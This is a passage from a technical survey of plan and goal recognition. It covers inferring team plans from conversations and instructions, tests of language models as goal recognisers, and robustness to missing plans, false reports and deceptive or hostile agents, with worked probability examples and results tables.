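Speakers also leave out what their listeners already know. STEAM's pilots skipped whole messages for this reason, and people skip parts of messages too. In an example from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), someone puts three plates on a table and asks a helper, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The helper can see that three of each are needed. An eavesdropper who doesn't know about the plates cannot work out the number, however good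 its utterance model is.

### Inferring a plan from the meeting that produced it

In *Inferring Team Task Plans from Human Meetings*, Kim, Chacha and Shah (2015) wanted robots to join an emergency team without an operator translating the team's plan for them. They recruited 48 pairs of people to plan responses to imaginary emergencies by text chat. In one scenario, radioactive material has leaked on a floor with eight rooms. Two robots must inspect every room, two medical crews must assess three patients, and a mechanic must fix two valves. Nobody may enter a room until a robot has inspected it. After 20 messages, the pair learns that one robot has broken down. In the other scenario, police and firefighters deal with two fires, a robbery and three places where crime is likely.

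Kim and colleagues' program has a formal description of the possible actions, resources, rules and goals, and a standard tool that checks whether a candidate plan is valid, meaning that it obeys the rules and reaches the goals. They did not use a plan library because emergencies seldom repeat. The leak scenario alone allows more than 10<sup>12</sup> plans.

Analysts read the chat for the program and turned each message into a list of actions, noting which should happen together and in what order. They skipped greetings and jokes and did not record whether the speaker was proposing, accepting or rejecting an idea.

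The utterance model treats the team's final plan as the hidden cause of these lists. It has three parts:

- A valid plan is e<sup>α</sup> times as likely as an invalid one before the conversation. An invalid plan remains possible because people make mistakes.
- Each action mentioned comes from the final plan with probability 0.8. Otherwise it is a random choice from all the actions in the conversation, which allows for errors and abandoned ideas.
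- A message usually puts its actions in the same relative order as the plan does. If its actions belong to steps 5, 7 and 2 of the plan, the message should put them second, third and first. A message with the right order gets e<sup>5</sup>, or about 150, times the weight of one with a wrong order.

Suppose the final plan has 12 actions and the conversation mentions 20 different ones. The next action mentioned will be a given action in the plan with probability 0.8/12 + 0.2/20, or 0.077, and a given action outside it with probability 0.2/20, or 0.01. Each mention therefore favours plans that include that action by nearly 8 to 1. In an earlier version of the program, α was 10, which favours valid plans by about 22,000 to 1. Five mentions of an action, at about 26,000 to 1, would just outweigh that, even if the pair brought the action up only to reject it.

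The model also does not use the order of the messages. Although people change their minds as they talk, Kim and colleagues found no clear link between when a pair suggested something and whether it ended up in the plan. Some pairs returned to their first ideas after discussing many others.

Because there are too many plans to list, the program takes one plan and repeatedly proposes small changes to it, such as moving an action one step earlier or deleting it. It accepts or rejects each change so that it spends most of its time on probable plans.

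The accuracy score averages three percentages: how many of the inferred actions were in the team's final plan, how many of the abandoned suggestions the program left out, and how many pairs of actions it put in the right order. As defined, none of these directly penalises the program for missing an action that the team had agreed on.

| Scenario | Pairs of people | Suggestions dropped | Full planning description | One patient and one robot missing | Inspection rule missing | No planning description |
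|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, before the breakdown | 13 | 38% | 86% | 78% | 86% | 65% |
| Leak, after the breakdown | 21 | 17% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 78% |
| Police and fire | 14 | 53% | 86% | 83% | 85% | 82% |

The planning description improved accuracy in all three cases, even with a patient and a robot missing. Kim and colleagues also ran the program 613 times with randomly chosen settings, and the description helped in 82% of the runs. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (Kim, Chacha and Shah, 2013) reports an accuracy gain from 77% to 83% in an earlier test with 23 pairs.

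The figures in the last row are doubtful. They are 86% with the full description and 82% without it, but the three percentages published for the police scenario average 94% and 86%. Two of the three are also identical under every condition, so one set may be a copying error.

A more serious problem is that the program started each search only two to five small changes away from the true plan, which a real observer would not know. If three of 12 actions were one step out of place, the starting plan would contain all the right actions and put most pairs of them in the right order. It could easily have scored more than 86% before the program used any of the conversation. The search proposed about 60,000 changes, which may have been enough to remove any effect of the starting plan, but a search from a random plan would have shown whether it was. The comparison between the columns is more reliable,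 because the program had the same advantage in each.

These scores are not comparable with Overseer's 84%, because Kim and colleagues inferred what a team had decided to do after its conversation had ended, whereas Overseer inferred how far a team had got through its plan. Kim and colleagues' method could supply the plan that Overseer then follows. However, Overseer also needs durations, π and μ, and a team that has just invented its plan has no earlier runs from which to estimate them.

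### Combining instructions with actions

Inverse planning infers agents' goals from their behaviour by assuming that agents choose efficient ways to reach their goals. Ramírez and Geffner's methods use only actions. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* adds an instruction that an outside observer hears one teammate give another.

A person and a robot work in a maze containing four coloured gems. The person wants one of the gems and may need the robot to fetch keys or unlock doors. For each gem, the program works out the best joint plan and selects the steps the robot must be told about. It then uses GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to estimate how likely a person would be to express those steps in the words the observer heard. The prompt includes seven examples of steps paired with instructions. The program uses GPT-3 only for this estimate and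 applies Bayes' rule to infer which gem the person wants.

In one maze, the person asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The green gem is unlikely to be the goal because the person could reach it without help, and the red gem is unlikely because it is closer to a red door. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, which are both near the blue door. The team's later movements show which of the two is the goal.

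The model also treats silence as evidence. It assumes that the person gives an instruction with probability 0.95 if the plan requires the robot's help and 0.05 if it doesn't. In this maze, three gems require help and the green one does not, so silence would raise the green gem's probability from 0.25 to 0.95/(0.95 + 3 × 0.05), or 0.86. The experiment did not test this, because all 20 scenarios included an instruction. For comparison, the researchers hid the instruction from half of the human observers and from a version of the model that did not assume there would be one.

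The table gives the average probability that people and the model assigned to the true goal.

| Observer and evidence | Before any action | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, instruction and actions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, instruction and actions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The first column comes closest to overhearing, since the observers had an instruction but had not yet seen anyone move. For both people and the model, the instruction alone was more useful than watching the team until midway. The next few actions added little, probably because the robot was mostly doing what observers already knew from the instruction.

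These observers had a lot of help because they could see the whole maze and knew that the goal was one of four gems. The researchers also decided by hand which actions were worth mentioning. The model assumes near-optimal behaviour, and the researchers noticed that the inferences could go wrong if the person stood still for a few turns.

### Instructions that leave something out

In the 2023 model, an instruction is assumed to cover all the help that the plan requires. Tan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, dropped this assumption. In their version, the speaker randomly picks some of the planned steps, up to a fixed number, and mentions only those. The program adds up the probabilities of all the selections that could have led to the instruction.

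Suppose a speaker has one of two equally likely goals. The first requires one red key, and the second requires two. The speaker asks for one red key. A speaker with the first goal has nothing else to ask for. A speaker with the second could ask for either key or for both, so two of the three possible requests are for a single key. If those three requests are equally likely, the first goal now has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. An observer who expected complete instructions would have almost ruled out the second goal. In one of the tests, the person asked for one red key but needed two, and the program fetched both.

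Tan and colleagues wrote their program for the helper rather than for an outside observer. They tested it on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in a simulated household, with goals such as setting tables and preparing ingredients. The table gives the average probability of the true goal.

| Evidence or method | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
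| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| People, with both | 0.67 | Not tested |
| GPT-4V, with both | 0.29 | Not tested |

The second row of the table corresponds to an eavesdropper's situation. Instructions were more useful than actions in both settings, but the two together were much more useful than either alone, because each resolved ambiguities in the other.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, had to answer directly from the rules, the instruction and a picture of the maze. Its score was barely above chance for four gems. It may have misread the picture rather than misunderstood the speaker, so the comparison does not show that language models need a separate planner to interpret instructions.

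The random selection is a crude account of what people leave unsaid. An utterance model could instead follow STEAM and make a message less likely to include a step that the listener can see is necessary. The program also considers every possible goal and plan in turn, which Tan and colleagues expect to become impractical when there are many.

Some language models can interpret indirect requests without a planner. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) compares them with people on instructions whose meaning depends on shared context. With a few worked examples in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the speaker's intention about as often as the human participants did; its lead of about 6% was well within what chance could produce. The examples raised its accuracy by 70% over a version without them.

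### Language models as goal recognisers

Gusmão's tests, described earlier, are this report's most detailed evidence on how well language models recognise goals. The tests gave the models formal lists of actions rather than messages, so the models didn't have to interpret what anyone meant.

Gusmão and colleagues chose four kinds of problem. In Blocks World, the agent stacks blocks. Campus has short plans and only two candidate goals. Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages. Dock-Worker Robots has plans of about 50 actions and many objects. Each cell in the table shows how often the true goal was among the top-ranked goals, first with 10% of the actions visible and then with all of them.

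| Problem | Candidate goals | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 20.3 | 44%, 100% | 63%, 99% | 53%, 77% | 43%, 41% | 0%, 23% |
| Campus | 2.0 | 87%, 100% | 93%, 87% | 93%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 80%, 0% |
| Driverlog | 7.1 | 45%, 100% | 65%, 100% | 44%, 96% | 45%, 46% | 0%, 0% |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 7.3 | 38%, 93% | 74%, 93% | 25%, 54% | 36%, 25% | 0%, 68% |

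GPT-4o scored perfectly on Campus but did worse on the other three problems, which shows that an easy test can be misleading. GPT-5.4 made good use of the extra actions in Driverlog but missed the goal almost half the time in Dock-Worker Robots. The models tended to overlook goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first goal. An operator could check for this bias by asking again with the goals in a different order.

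The prompt may have put some models at a disadvantage by asking for the scores before the explanation. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. It probably worked through each problem before filling in the scores, so part of its lead may reflect the extra reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues suggest testing a prompt that asks for the reasoning first.

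Extra reasoning does not always help. In *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?*, Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin (2025) had two small models predict players' next actions and write them as game commands. They concluded that the task did not require a reasoning model. However, changing a single sentence of the prompt could greatly change the output.

The next table gives the average cost of one answer in Gusmão's tests.

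| Method | Time | Total tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 3 seconds | None | Runs locally |
| GPT-4o | 10 seconds | 3,000 | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 seconds | 3,300 | $0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | About 2 minutes | 11,500 | Runs locally |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 8 to 10 minutes | 18,700 | Runs locally |

The two slowest models ran on a single older graphics card, so faster hardware would shorten their times. At these prices, asking GPT-5.4 about the evacuation team after each of a run's 45 or so message exchanges would cost about 90 cents. The delay is a bigger obstacle than the price, since Overseer updates its estimates about once a second. A language model could still turn each message into a list of actions, as Kim's analysts did by hand, while a faster program kept track of the probabilities. The language model would then have to run only when someone sent a message.

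### Overhearing people

"Overhearing agent" now also refers to an assistant that listens to people talking and offers help without joining in. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys such assistants, which might, for example, detect that colleagues have agreed on a meeting time and propose a calendar entry. The survey takes the term from proposals of the early 2000s, in which some programs listened to messages between others and made suggestions. Those early programs, like Overseer, already had knowledge of the task, whereas an assistant at a family dinner has no advance description of how the conversation will go.

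Like Overseer, these assistants have to infer intentions without asking. Their task is easier in one respect, because users can dismiss a bad suggestion, whereas an operator may act on a wrong report about a helicopter. Zhu and Callison-Burch list how to measure helpfulness as an open problem and report no accuracy figures of their own. They also note that a written transcript loses pauses and hesitations that could reveal uncertainty. Consent is another open problem, since an assistant that serves one person also records everyone else in the room.

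Evidence about larger groups is weak. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that tests of whether models can infer participants' beliefs and intentions use synthetic conversations, which may not resemble real ones. Some studies also infer goals from text that is not in the agents' own words. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, infers a game-show contestant's goals from descriptions of what the contestant did.

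### Overseer's assumptions in these studies

Overseer relies on known plans, truthful messages and a coherent team. The four studies with the most detailed results tested these assumptions unevenly.

| Study | Known plans | Truthful messages | Coherent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Tested by removing part or all of the planning description | Partly tested: speakers made mistakes and changed their minds, but had no reason to lie | Assumed |
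| *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* | Assumed: four possible goals and known rules | Assumed | Assumed: the model treats the team as one agent |
| Tan and colleagues | Assumed | Partly tested: instructions were vague or incomplete, but honest | Assumed when the person plans for both, although the helper does not know the goal |
| Gusmão and colleagues | Assumed: the list of goals includes the true one | No messages | Only one agent's plan |

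None of the four studies used conversations among language-model agents or followed a team of a dozen members through a mission as Overseer did. The two that used instructions had only one speaker each, so disagreements could not appear in the messages.

After each chat in Kim's experiment, both partners wrote down the plan they thought they had agreed on, and an analyst settled any differences to produce a single correct answer. Counting those differences first would have tested coherence by showing how often two people leave the same conversation with different plans.

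## What if the observer's assumptions about the agents are wrong?

Kaminka and colleagues had good reason to trust the plan library and the messages because the team's own operator wrote the script and ran Overseer, so the agents had no motive to lie or hide information. Overseer also needs no stronger assumptions about the messages than the agents do. If a pilot announces a landing by mistake, the pilot's teammates will believe it too, so Overseer may be wrong about the pilot but still right about everyone else.

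This defence fails if the observer is a rival, or if an intruder has taken over one of the agents. Galstyan, Mitra and Cohen (2007) object in *Detecting and Tracking Hostile Plans in the Hats World* that a system that treats every message as true cannot detect deception, and that Overseer's method works only if the observer knows the team and its members beforehand. Even a friendly operator may have an out-of-date script or agents that make mistakes.

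### Plans missing from the library

Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses the observer considers. These probabilities add up to 1 even if every hypothesis is wrong, so the best of several wrong hypotheses can look almost certain.

Suppose an observer's library of plans for computer intruders contains only theft and vandalism, but the intruder wants to use the machine to send spam. Neither plan fits the intruder's actions well. If the theft plan gives each observed action a probability of 0.02 and the vandalism plan gives it 0.01, each action doubles the odds of theft. After five actions, the observer gives theft a probability of 32/33, or 0.97. Yet the theft plan gave those five actions a probability of only about 3 in a billion. Normalising hides this poor fit because it keeps only the ratio between the two plans.

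One remedy is to add an "unknown plan" hypothesis that makes no specific predictions. Suppose there are ten kinds of action and the unknown plan gives each a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that the unknown plan has a prior of 0.01 and the two known plans have priors of 0.495 each.

| Actions seen | Theft, with two hypotheses | Theft, with three | Vandalism, with three | Unknown plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
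| 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | Under 0.001 | 0.98 |

The extra hypothesis does little harm when the library is right. If the intruder were a thief, and the theft plan gave each action a probability of 0.5, the probability of the unknown plan would fall below 1 in 100,000 after five actions.

However, the unknown plan doesn't predict what the agent will do next, and it takes several observations to overcome its low prior. An eavesdropper who hears from an agent once or twice in a run would seldom have enough. Overseer has no unknown-plan hypothesis, so if an agent silently did something outside the script, Overseer would report it as moving through the script at the usual pace.

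Sometimes the observer is looking for behaviour that matches no plan in the library. Avrahami-Zilberbrand applied symbolic matching to video tracks of people walking, so that the program could flag unusual behaviour, such as someone turning round and going back. The method needs no prior for unknown plans, but any normal behaviour missing from the library will cause a false alarm.

A library may also work well if it contains something close to the true plan. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes a pursuit game in which Barrett and colleagues found that an agent performed well with unfamiliar partners as long as it knew similar ones. Another program in the survey adds a new agent type when none of its existing types is close enough. The survey also cites Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that players' predictions come arbitrarily close to the truth if they assign a nonzero probability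 to every event that can happen. An observer that assigns zero probability to the agent's true behaviour does not meet this condition.

Recent research often does not address this problem. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) and *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) question other assumptions, but in both papers the true goal is always one of the candidates.

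### False and missing reports

A false message can cause larger errors when the observer assumes coherence. If one transport pilot mistakenly announces Transport-Operations, YOYO\* infers that the whole flight team, including the escorts, has reached the landing zone.

An observer could instead allow for mistakes. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 0.05 to the team having reached the landing zone. A pilot would announce the team's arrival with probability 0.9 if the team were there, and with probability 0.01 by mistake if it were not. After the announcement, the observer should assign a probability of 0.045/(0.045 + 0.0095), or about 0.83, to the team being there, whereas Overseer would assign 1.

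Planning-based methods have a similar weakness. If no plan for a goal can produce everything in the record, Ramírez and Geffner's methods in effect rule that goal out, so one false report can eliminate the true goal. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, replace this strict test with penalties. They give each plan a combined cost:

V = cost of the plan + b<sub>1</sub>M + b<sub>2</sub>N.

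M is the number of missing reports, which are observable changes the plan would have caused but the record does not contain. N is the number of noisy reports, which no action in the plan explains. In the tests, b<sub>1</sub> was 2 and b<sub>2</sub> was 4, so a noisy report counted twice as much as a missing one.

Suppose the record shows an intruder scanning a system, breaking in, gaining root privileges and cleaning up, and each action costs 1. Theft takes five actions and explains all four reports, but the record should also show the intruder copying data. That missing report adds 2, for a combined cost of 7. Vandalism takes four actions, but the record should also show a changed web page, which adds 2, and the report about root privileges must be false, which adds 4, for a combined cost of 10. Theft is the better explanation, but vandalism remains possible.

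To find such explanations with an ordinary planner, Sohrabi and colleagues add two special actions for each report. One explains the report and adds nothing to the plan's score, but it can be used only if the reported fact is true at that point in the plan. The other discards the report and adds b<sub>2</sub> to the score. The planner must explain or discard every report in order. The score also rises by b<sub>1</sub> whenever an action causes an observable change that is not in the record. The plans with the lowest scores are then the ones with the lowest V.

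The program generates a set of plans and gives each a weight of 1 − V/ΣV, where ΣV is the sum of V over the set. It then normalises the weights and adds them up for each goal to get that goal's probability. If the two plans above were the whole set, theft would have a probability of 0.59 and vandalism 0.41. With 1,000 plans, every weight would be close to 1 before normalisation, so a goal's probability would depend mainly on how many plans led to it. The formula includes a constant that can offset this effect.

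Sohrabi and colleagues compared two versions of their program with the 2010 method on more than 1,000 problems. One version used the 1,000 lowest-cost plans, and the other used 50 plans chosen to differ from one another. The table shows how often the true goal ranked first or tied for first on problems where two random false reports made up about 12% of the record. The results are averaged over records that kept 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the true observations.

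| Problem | Candidate goals | 2010 method | 1,000 cheapest plans | 50 varied plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 20 | 27% | 9% | 39% |
| Campus | 2 | 93% | 80% | 56% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 7% | 36% | 64% |
| Grid | 5 | 1% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties helped greatly in Kitchen and Grid, where the 2010 method almost always failed. In Campus, the 2010 method did better, and the version with varied plans was only slightly more accurate than chance. The version with the lowest-cost plans did badly in Intrusion, mainly because it ran out of time.

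The version with varied plans ranked the true goal first in 49% of the noisy problems, compared with 32% for the 2010 method. The paper's headline figures are higher, at 79% and 35%, because they include every problem in which the true goal had a probability above 0.05, even if it was not ranked first.

Later work adds learning from past data. *Robust Neurosymbolic Goal and Plan Recognition* reports that combining learning and planning worked better than using either alone when records were both noisy and sparse. *An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem*, by Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith, extends methods for handling missing and unexplainable observations to groups of agents.

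### Agents that plan imperfectly

Overseer assumes that its agents follow the script, but not that they are efficient. Its values of π and μ reflect whatever habits the agents showed in earlier runs. Methods that generate plans as needed usually assume that agents prefer efficient plans.

Probabilistic methods can already tolerate small lapses, such as when a cook making soup picks up a plate, an example from Zhang and colleagues. Allowing for an agent that makes its own goal impossible is harder. Suppose an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck at the second. No plan now leads to the blue gem, so a method that assumes the agent's goal is still achievable will wrongly rule out the blue gem.

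Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that looks only a limited distance ahead. The agent explores a random number of possible future states, heads for a promising one, and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. While planning, it chooses which state to explore next with a probability proportional to

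e<sup>−f/γ</sup>,

where f is the cost of reaching that state plus an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. An agent with a small search budget may notice that the first door brings it closer to the gem but not that it will need a second key.

The observer's program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), uses weighted samples like Bui and colleagues' program, but each sample in SIPS is a possible goal with a partial plan. SIPS extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. It can also bring back a goal that it dropped too early.

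Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a method that assumes the agent knows the best policy but sometimes makes mistakes in following it. In one maze, the agent picked up a key and then turned back for another. Eight people who watched this changed their guess about the agent's goal from the yellow gem to the blue one, and SIPS's estimate changed in the same way. The other method still rated yellow as more likely because it treated turning back as a fairly likely mistake. Over ten such paths, the correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the other method.

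The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three-quarters of the agent's path, and the average computing time per step.

| Problem | Candidate goals | SIPS | Slips only | Time, SIPS | Time, slips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 2.6 s | 0.2 s |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 0.9 s | 154 s |
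| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 4.2 s | 64 s |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 28 s | 1,069 s |

Most of this lead comes from faster computation. In the larger problems, the comparison method usually stopped before its calculations had converged. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the agent's path in advance, which no online observer could have, the method beat SIPS at the three-quarter point in all four problems.

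The simulated agents that produced these figures also planned much as SIPS assumes. On paths from five people, SIPS was right at the three-quarter point 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the block problem. With simulated agents that judged their progress very crudely, accuracy in the block problem fell to 43%.

Some agents are inefficient in a consistent way. Elhadad and colleagues imagine a person who has two equally short routes to a grocery shop, north then east or east then north, and always goes north first to pass through a park. If this person sets off east, the shop is an unlikely destination, but an observer who considers only distance will give it the same probability as a workplace for which going east is just as direct.

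The GRAIL system learns agents' habits from recorded journeys. It trains one model of behaviour for each goal and chooses the goal whose model best matches the agent's actions. In a small grid world with habitual agents, it almost always identified the right goal. A method that had learned the best routes scored only 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. When agents were merely inefficient, GRAIL scored about 0.1 to 0.3 higher than that method. But it needs example journeys for every goal.

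An efficient agent's goal can still be hard to recognise, because one goal may have several equally good plans. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that standard tests do not check whether a recogniser can identify the same goal from different plans. They generated five plans for each goal and tested the landmark method. The table gives the method's average precision (the share of the goals it named that were correct) under two rules for counting a goal as recognised.

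| Share of actions seen | Right for at least one of the five plans | Right for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

With few actions visible, success therefore depended heavily on which plan the agent happened to choose.

### Agents that try to mislead

An agent can use an observer's expectations to mislead the observer. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), the observer expects the agent to follow roughly the most efficient path to its goal. An agent that knows this can choose a path that suggests a different goal.

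Such deception may not require a longer path. In the earlier grid example, an agent bound for L can go all the way to M's square before turning left and still take a shortest path to L. Until it turns, the 2010 method ranks M first.

Geib and Goldman allowed for hostile agents that hide some of their actions. Lisý, Píbil and colleagues (2012), in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition*, object that such methods treat actions as missing by accident. A hostile agent chooses its whole plan partly to avoid detection, and the observer should account for that choice.

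Suppose an intruder can expect to gain 9 from plan A, 9 from plan B and 7 from plan C, and the observations alone suggest probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An ordinary recogniser picks C. Multiplying each probability by the gain gives 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5, which still favours C. But a fully rational intruder would never choose C, because A and B both offer a larger gain. B is then the most likely plan, with a probability of 0.6.

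Lisý and colleagues model the situation as a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. At each step the intruder chooses an action and the observer chooses a detector setting, and neither sees the other's choice. The intruder's payoff is the value of the completed plan divided by one more than the number of its actions that the observer identified correctly.

In a small invented game, plan A is worth 12 and plan B is worth 8, and each consists of one action. The observer can watch for A or for B. It always detects the action it is watching for, and detection halves the payoff.

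| Intruder's choice | Observer watches for A | Observer watches for B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 12 |
| Plan B | 8 | 4 |

If the observer always watched for A, the intruder would choose B and gain 8. If the intruder always chose A, the observer would watch for it and hold the gain to 6. Both sides do better by being unpredictable. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing its strategy alone, the intruder chooses A with probability 0.4 and the observer watches for A with probability 0.8. The intruder's strategy guarantees an average gain of at least 7.2, and the observer's strategy keeps it from going higher.

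The observer can use the equilibrium to decide where to look and to set the prior probability of each plan. In this game, the more valuable plan is less likely because the intruder expects the observer to watch for it.

Real games are too large to solve this way. With five choices for each side at each of ten steps, the full tree of possible games has more than 10<sup>20</sup> nodes. Lisý and colleagues' program keeps a smaller tree for each player and plays many simulated games, increasingly choosing the actions that have worked well. They expected it to approach the equilibrium but had not proved that it would.

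They tested it on a simplified computer network with 12 kinds of action, more than 150,000 possible attack plans and three detector settings. The program limited the attacker's payoff more than choosing settings at random or always using the same one. It did only slightly worse than an observer that knew the plan in advance and always used the best setting. The program ranked the true plan first in 38.6% of runs, and the true plan's median rank was fifth.

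The attacks in this test came from the program's own model of a rational attacker. They followed only five plans, each used 200 times, so always guessing the same plan would have been right in 20% of runs. The program did worst on the fifth plan, which the model attacker was least likely to choose. A human intruder might behave even less rationally, or value the plans differently.

A deceiver and an observer may also meet more than once. According to *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), existing recognisers do not account for how an observer should adapt over repeated encounters, so the paper's experiments use a neural network that can learn.

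Deception has limits because some steps in a plot are unavoidable. *A Causal Analysis of the Plots of Intelligent Adversaries* (Ramiah, Hastie and colleagues, 2025) models a plot as a series of preparatory phases that the adversary must pass through, and uses the model to compare possible defences.

### A few hostile agents in a large population

Lisý and colleagues' observer knows there is an attacker. In other settings, the observer must first find the hostile agents among many harmless ones.

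*The Hats Simulator* (Cohen and Morrison, 2004) describes an artificial society for testing programs that try to infer agents' plans. Up to 100,000 agents travel to meetings and trade "capabilities". A hostile group needs a particular set of capabilities to destroy a landmark, and its members can pass them along through a long series of meetings, some of which are decoys. Harmless agents outnumber hostile ones by orders of magnitude. Information requests, false arrests and destroyed landmarks all count against the player.

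Galstyan and colleagues tried a much smaller version with 20 agents. They gave the program the sides of ten agents, and five of the other ten were hostile. In their model, two agents on the same side are four times as likely to meet as two on opposite sides. The program updated its estimates after each meeting and identified all five hidden hostile agents.

The high share of hostile agents in the population (the base rate) made it much easier to infer which agents were hostile. Each meeting with a known hostile agent quadruples the odds that the other agent is hostile, but the final odds also depend on the base rate.

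| Meetings with known hostile agents | Probability if half are hostile | Probability if 1 in 1,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.51 |

The program also considered every combination of sides for the unknown agents. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, and each additional agent doubles the number, so a population of thousands would need an approximate method. Galstyan and colleagues left deliberate deception for later work.

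The base rate matters just as much when a detector seems accurate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agents are hostile, and a detector flags 95% of the hostile agents and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 hostile agents and 999 harmless ones, so a flagged agent has less than a 9% chance of being hostile. Even if the detector flagged only 0.1% of the harmless agents, about half of its alarms would be false. An operator watching a friendly team for rare failures faces the same problem.

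The first detector raises about 10.5 false alarms for every true one, so arresting everyone it flags is worthwhile only if catching one hostile agent prevents more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a false arrest causes.

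## How can an observer obtain better evidence?

An operator who is still unsure between several hypotheses can seek more evidence instead of waiting for the next message, by asking an agent what it is doing, listening to different agents, placing a sensor where the possible plans diverge, or having the agents send more informative messages. Each option takes time or resources, so it helps to estimate how much uncertainty it would remove.

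### Asking the agent

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. If hypothesis i has probability p<sub>i</sub>, the entropy is

H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>.

Entropy is 0 when the observer is certain, 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

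Suppose a transport pilot has been silent for several minutes. The observer assigns a probability of 0.5 to the pilot still flying to the pick-up point, 0.25 to the civilians boarding, 0.125 to the pilot flying them to safety, and 0.125 to the pilot dropping them off there. The observer's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1.75 bits.

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
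| Have you reached the pick-up point yet? | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Are you flying? | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| Have you left the pick-up point? | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Have you reached the safe area? | 0.125 | 0.54 |
| Are you executing Execute-Mission? | 1 | 0 |

The best question splits the probability in half. A "no" would leave only one hypothesis, and a "yes" would leave three with an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the average entropy after the answer would be 0.75 bits. Entropy treats all uncertainty as equally important, but an operator who only needs to know whether the civilians are safe should ask about the safe area.

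In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2016) used this measure to choose a series of questions. They worked with VirtualLabs, a program in which chemistry students run simulated experiments. To find out which of four substances react, a student can mix them in pairs or put all four in one flask. The first mixture may fit both strategies, and students also make mistakes and try things out, so the number of hypotheses grows quickly.

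Each question asks whether a particular plan is part of what the student intends. The answers are harder to use because the plans in the hypotheses are often incomplete. Suppose one hypothesis gives details for only the first half of a plan and another for only the second half. If the student confirms the first version, the program must keep both hypotheses, because both versions could develop into the same complete plan. After a "yes", the program therefore removes only the hypotheses in which no plan could develop into a version of the confirmed one. After a "no", it removes the hypotheses that contain the rejected plan or a more detailed version of it.

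In one of the paper's examples, these rules eliminate only one of four hypotheses, whichever answer the student gives. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the question reduces the entropy only from 2 bits to 1.58.

Mirsky and colleagues tested the method on 35 records of students' work. The table shows the average number of questions asked before no further question could help. For comparison, the third column shows how many questions would be needed if each one halved the average number of hypotheses.

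| Actions seen | Hypotheses | Perfect halving | Highest information gain | Most probable plan | Random plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 5 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 363 | 9 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 2,011 | 11 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 36.3 |
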